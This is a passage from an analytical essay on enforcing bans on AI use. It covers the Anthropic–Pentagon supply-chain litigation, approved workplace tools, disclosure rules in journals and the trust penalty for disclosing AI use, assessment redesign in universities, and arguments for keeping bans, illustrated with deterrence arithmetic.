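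The government had relied on two separate legal grounds, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation that violated the First Amendment. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports limits on defence contractors as well as on the military, though only for the contractors' Pentagon work.

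The dispute makes Anthropic's two restrictions more credible than most. Publishing a usage policy costs almost nothing, and providers can change their terms at any time for the great majority of the products that Newman and Sawicki studied. Anthropic kept these two restrictions even though dropping them could have saved a $200 million contract. That is good evidence of what the company was willing to sell in February 2026, but not of how the Department had used Claude until then. The Department also remains free to buy from suppliers that accept "any lawful use".

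In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, a supplier that publishes similar limits could lose defence contractors' business as well as the Pentagon's, so some suppliers may leave the limits out.

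## Alternatives to a ban that cannot be checked

An unenforceable ban can do some good and still be a poor choice if an alternative would achieve the same with fewer drawbacks. Employers can supply AI tools, journals can let authors use AI if they disclose it, and universities can examine students in person. Anyone who receives a piece of work can also judge it on its merits, however it was produced. Institutions have tried all of these, and each has some of the same problems as a ban.

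### Approved tools

On 7 September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on shadow AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency told organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, since they can't block every AI tool. It recommended clear limits on what counts as secure use, and a culture in which staff can talk openly about the tools they want. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the agency attributes the problem to approved tools that often don't meet employees' needs and policies that are unclear or too strict.

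A good approved tool reduces what an employee gains by breaking the rules, which is b in Becker's inequality. The employee in the earlier examples gains $50 a week from a forbidden chatbot. If her employer supplies a tool worth $45 a week to her, she gains only $5 more by using the forbidden one. A possible loss of $20,000 then deters her at a weekly detection probability of 0.025%, a tenth of the probability needed before. If the approved tool is slow and worth only $15 a week to her, she still gains $35 by breaking the rules.

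Many approved AI tools seem not to meet all of employees' needs. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs.

There is little before-and-after data on unapproved use. Deel cites a report by the security company Netskope, according to which the share of AI users with an employer-managed account rose to 62% over a year. This doesn't show that personal use fell, because people who get a company account may keep using their own. Many apparently do. In an early 2026 survey of 12,004 employees and managers by the research firm Gartner, also cited by Deel, 88% of those with an employer-provided AI tool also used a personal one for work.

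The 88% doesn't show that approved tools are useless because, like PagerDuty's figure for forbidden use, it doesn't separate occasional users from daily ones. Someone who moves nine-tenths of their AI use to the company tool, including everything that involves customer data, still counts towards the 88%. An employer would need to know how much sensitive material goes to each tool, which surveys rarely measure. Some staff may also prefer a personal account because the employer can't read it, and a company tool that logs every question won't reassure people who hide their AI use from managers.

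Allowing some AI use makes it easier to find out what people need. In *Your policy is why they went around you*, Heaton (2026) suggests asking staff which tools they use and what the tools save them, without punishing anyone for their answers. Heaton's firm sells this kind of advice, but the suggestion is easy to try.

### Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule permits AI use but requires people to state it. Some open-source projects have one, and US officials have considered one for companies that use Chinese models. The statement helps readers decide what to check. The rule also lets people be honest about using AI. Under a ban, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out, a peer reviewer who used AI can't acknowledge it without admitting a violation, and one who didn't use it can't prove that they didn't.

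The same paper says a yes-or-no declaration is almost certainly inadequate, because it doesn't distinguish a researcher who used AI to polish the English from one who used it to generate the statistical analysis. Journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* mostly wanted authors to name the tool, say what they used it for and accept responsibility for the result.

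In principle, people should be less tempted to break a disclosure rule than a ban. Someone who breaks a ban gains all the time that AI saves, while someone who breaks a disclosure rule gains only by avoiding the consequences of admitting use, such as embarrassment. If avoiding embarrassment is worth $10 a week and using the tool is worth $50, a $20,000 penalty deters concealment at a weekly detection probability of 0.05%, while a ban needs 0.25%. But a false "no" on a disclosure form is as hard to detect as secret use under a ban. Researchers who took part in design sessions for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honour system because nobody verifies it.

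Most authors who use AI don't seem to disclose it. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 papers submitted to 49 medical journals between April and November 2024, when the publisher, BMJ Group, required authors to disclose AI use. Authors disclosed it for only 5.7% of the papers, but in surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the surveys asked about researchers' work in general, not a particular paper. If 60% of researchers used AI, each in a third of their papers, only 20% of single-author papers would have any AI use to disclose. The share would be higher for papers with several authors, which widens the gap again.

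The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) made a more direct comparison by running a detector on its own submissions. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that 23% of the abstracts the AACR received in 2024 contained AI-generated text. The AACR required authors to disclose their AI use, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a Nature article quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

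The most quoted figure, about 0.1%, is much lower. It comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which found that 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI use. In early 2025 the disclosure rate was 0.43%, and He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed its use. They probably missed some disclosures, because they counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals ask for disclosure in a separate section before the references or in the submission system.

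He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies, and found that AI-written text had grown equally fast in both. This is weak evidence that the policies failed, because nearly all of them allowed AI for writing and editing. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 counted as having a policy for the whole period. The disclosures are stronger evidence. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published about two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, so the requirement doesn't seem to have made authors noticeably more open.

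Disclosure has since become much more common, at least in economics. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) examined 24 series of working papers, which economists circulate before publication. Almost none of the papers contained a disclosure of AI use in early 2023, but about one in five did between July and October 2026. Even so, only about one in eight of the papers that a detector flagged as AI-like contained a disclosure, and the detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that had one. Four in five disclosures with enough detail to classify mentioned coding, data work or other analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose. A journal that used a detector to check its authors' statements would therefore miss most of the AI use that economists report voluntarily.

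People disagree about how much undisclosed AI use is dishonest. He and Bu mention unclear rules and authors' fear for their reputations. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, the data scientist Alex Glynn rejects their description of nondisclosure as a "cautious approach" and calls it a lie. But he also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", since nobody knows where it ends. An author who believes her use was light hasn't lied. Some people ignore disclosure forms. At one UK business school, 74% of students left a compulsory AI declaration on their coursework blank. The school could refuse to mark work without a completed declaration, but it would then receive many more declarations and couldn't tell which were true.

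### The penalty for honesty

Authors who fear that disclosing AI use will harm their reputations have some reason to. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), people consistently trusted professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others less when they disclosed using AI than when they didn't. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, and trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see AI-assisted work as a less proper way of doing the job. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

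Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. In an article for a general audience, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a designer loses 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and would lose 40% if somebody else revealed it. She loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it is 5%, she loses an average of 2%. Schilke and Reimann say that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if an organisation enforces disclosure strictly, for instance with detectors. But an organisation that could do that might also be able to enforce a ban.

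Disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when they knew that AI had been involved. Many of them favoured disclosure as a professional norm, and without it they focused on looking for telltale phrases. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, only detailed disclosures lowered trust. This small study suggests that the editors who want authors to name the tool and the task may be asking for the kind of disclosure that reduces trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that studies of advertising have produced conflicting results and that the evidence it reviews comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

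Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the trust penalty for disclosing AI use will fade as AI use becomes normal. If it does, a disclosure rule will become easier to follow, though early disclosers will have borne most of the penalty. For now, the rule has the same flaw as a ban, because people who honestly disclose their AI use are trusted less than those who conceal it.

### Changing the task

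Universities have moved furthest from bans. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 55 policy and guidance documents, mostly from universities. Only four prohibit AI by default, while 24 permit it within limits and 14 leave the decision to individual staff or programmes. Of the 23 documents that address AI detectors, 16 avoid or ban them, five treat a detector's result as only an indication, and one relies on supervised conditions instead. The remaining document, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use detectors.

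These counts are of documents, not universities. Nine of the documents come from King's College London, about ten are publishers' policies for authors, and nearly half are British. A language model proposed the coding, and only Ansari checked it. The distrust of detectors partly reflects tests of older, less accurate tools, which often mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI text.

Replacing a ban with more detailed instructions may not change much. *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes changes that only tell students what they may do from changes to the assessment itself. The popular "traffic light" system, which labels each assignment by how much AI use it allows, belongs to the first group. According to Duke Kunshan University's summary of the argument, it works only if students know the rules, understand them and choose to comply. A red light on a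 take-home essay is still a ban, and it may mislead readers of the marks into assuming that students wrote the essays without AI.

Ansari gives the example of an assignment to describe the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory in 500 words. A chatbot can do this in seconds. If the teacher asks students to apply the theory to an unfamiliar case instead, the chatbot may need a better prompt, but it can still draft a plausible answer. Ansari calls such changes friction and expects them to stop working as models improve. Asking the student to defend particular choices in the essay in a short conversation should keep working for longer. A student who doesn't understand the work will struggle to explain it whether or not she used AI, so the teacher no longer needs to know whether she did.

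When one undergraduate course replaced a take-home exam that allowed AI with a supervised exam in person, the failure rate rose to 18.4%, from between 2% and 6% in the previous four years. This is some evidence that supervised assessment reveals more about what students have learned, as students who had learned little may have been passing the take-home exam. But some students do worse in an exam hall for other reasons, and the researchers warned that other things had changed at the same time.

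Oral examinations of 15 minutes each would take 75 hours in a course with 300 students, and students who are nervous or speak English as a second language may do badly even if they know the material. Ansari also found that hardly anyone has tested whether these redesigned assessments measure learning better. One critic, Curtis, wants to keep a middle category of work in which students may use AI within limits, and would enforce the limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari replies that such limits do little unless someone also checks what the student understands.

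Other institutions could use the method on a smaller scale. ICML received roughly 53,000 reviews under its ban, so a 15-minute conversation about each would take over 13,000 hours. Questioning reviewers about one review in fifty, chosen at random, would take about 265 hours. A reviewer with five reviews would then have nearly a 10% chance of a call, about the same as the lower estimate of the marker's detection rate. The calls would catch reviewers who hadn't read the paper but miss those who had read it and then asked AI to write the review, which a conference could accept if it mainly wants informed reviews.

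### Judging the output

A rule against bad work, like the one the Mississippi judge applied to false citations, applies no matter how someone produced the work. If chatbots cause 100 errors in a firm's sales forecasts and the firm can trace only five of them to AI, a ban lets it punish at most five people. A rule that forecasters must check their figures covers all 100 errors, as well as those people make without AI.

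Editors may already be judging AI-assisted papers on their merits to some extent. At the AACR's journals, manuscripts with AI-generated text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review. Evanko and Di Natale can't say whether the AI made these papers worse or whether authors with weaker papers used it more, but the difference hardly matters to an editor who wants good papers.

This approach fails when the harm doesn't show in the output. A memo can be excellent even though its author pasted a customer list into a public chatbot to write it. In education, the approach may even reward the wrong students. Ansari describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Compared with the control group, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions but about 17% worse in an exam without it. A version designed as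 a tutor, with safeguards, raised practice scores further and didn't lower exam scores. A teacher who marked only the practice work would have given both AI groups the best marks and missed that one of them did worse in the exam.

It also fails when people object to the use itself, as Górny did on ethical grounds. They want others not to use AI, which only a ban requires, so compensation for errors wouldn't address their objection.

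Checking output takes time too, and AI makes it easy to produce more. If a contributor with a chatbot can submit 12 patches an hour and a maintainer needs 20 minutes to judge each one, the maintainer needs four hours to review an hour of submissions. Holding the contributor responsible for bad patches doesn't give the maintainer those hours back, especially if the contributor is anonymous. Some errors appear only years later, after their author has left.

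### Reasons to keep the ban

When an institution lifts a ban, people who obeyed it because they thought others disapproved of AI may conclude that nobody minds any more. Turnout in some Swiss cantons fell when they abolished their voting duty, and ICML's ban reduced AI use even though most violators escaped detection. An institution that replaces its ban may therefore lose compliance it didn't know it had, because it can't easily tell who was obeying.

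The AACR's experience is less encouraging. After it forbade reviewers to use AI in late 2023, the number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter, then began to climb again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26%. The ban may still have slowed the later growth, but there was no comparison group without a ban to test this. Fatal crashes also dropped only briefly after texting bans.

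A rule can also be worth having before anyone can check it, because documents last and detection may improve. The AACR's study used a detector on submissions going back to 2021, so AI use in a review that seemed undetectable at the time may be detected later. Suppose a student uses AI to write her thesis and would lose $50,000 if her university withdrew her degree. A 0.1% chance that the university will catch her this year costs her $50 on average, but if she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will be able to prove it later, that costs her $5,000. The university can fairly punish her only if it had forbidden AI when she wrote the thesis. This argument doesn't help where nothing survives to examine, and checking old texts would still require a detector accurate enough to justify taking away a degree.

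Carrigan (2026) defends written rules against Corbin and colleagues on other grounds. He argues that clear rules give teachers and students a way to start talking about AI, which allows shared norms to emerge, and that they make it possible to handle misconduct more precisely. He accepts that they don't solve the problem. Corbin and colleagues object that developing such rules takes time that universities could spend redesigning assessments. That is a serious drawback if a committee spends a year refining a traffic-light scheme, but a department can write a short rule in an afternoon. Redesigning every assessment in a degree could take years, and students will keep handing in essays in the meantime.
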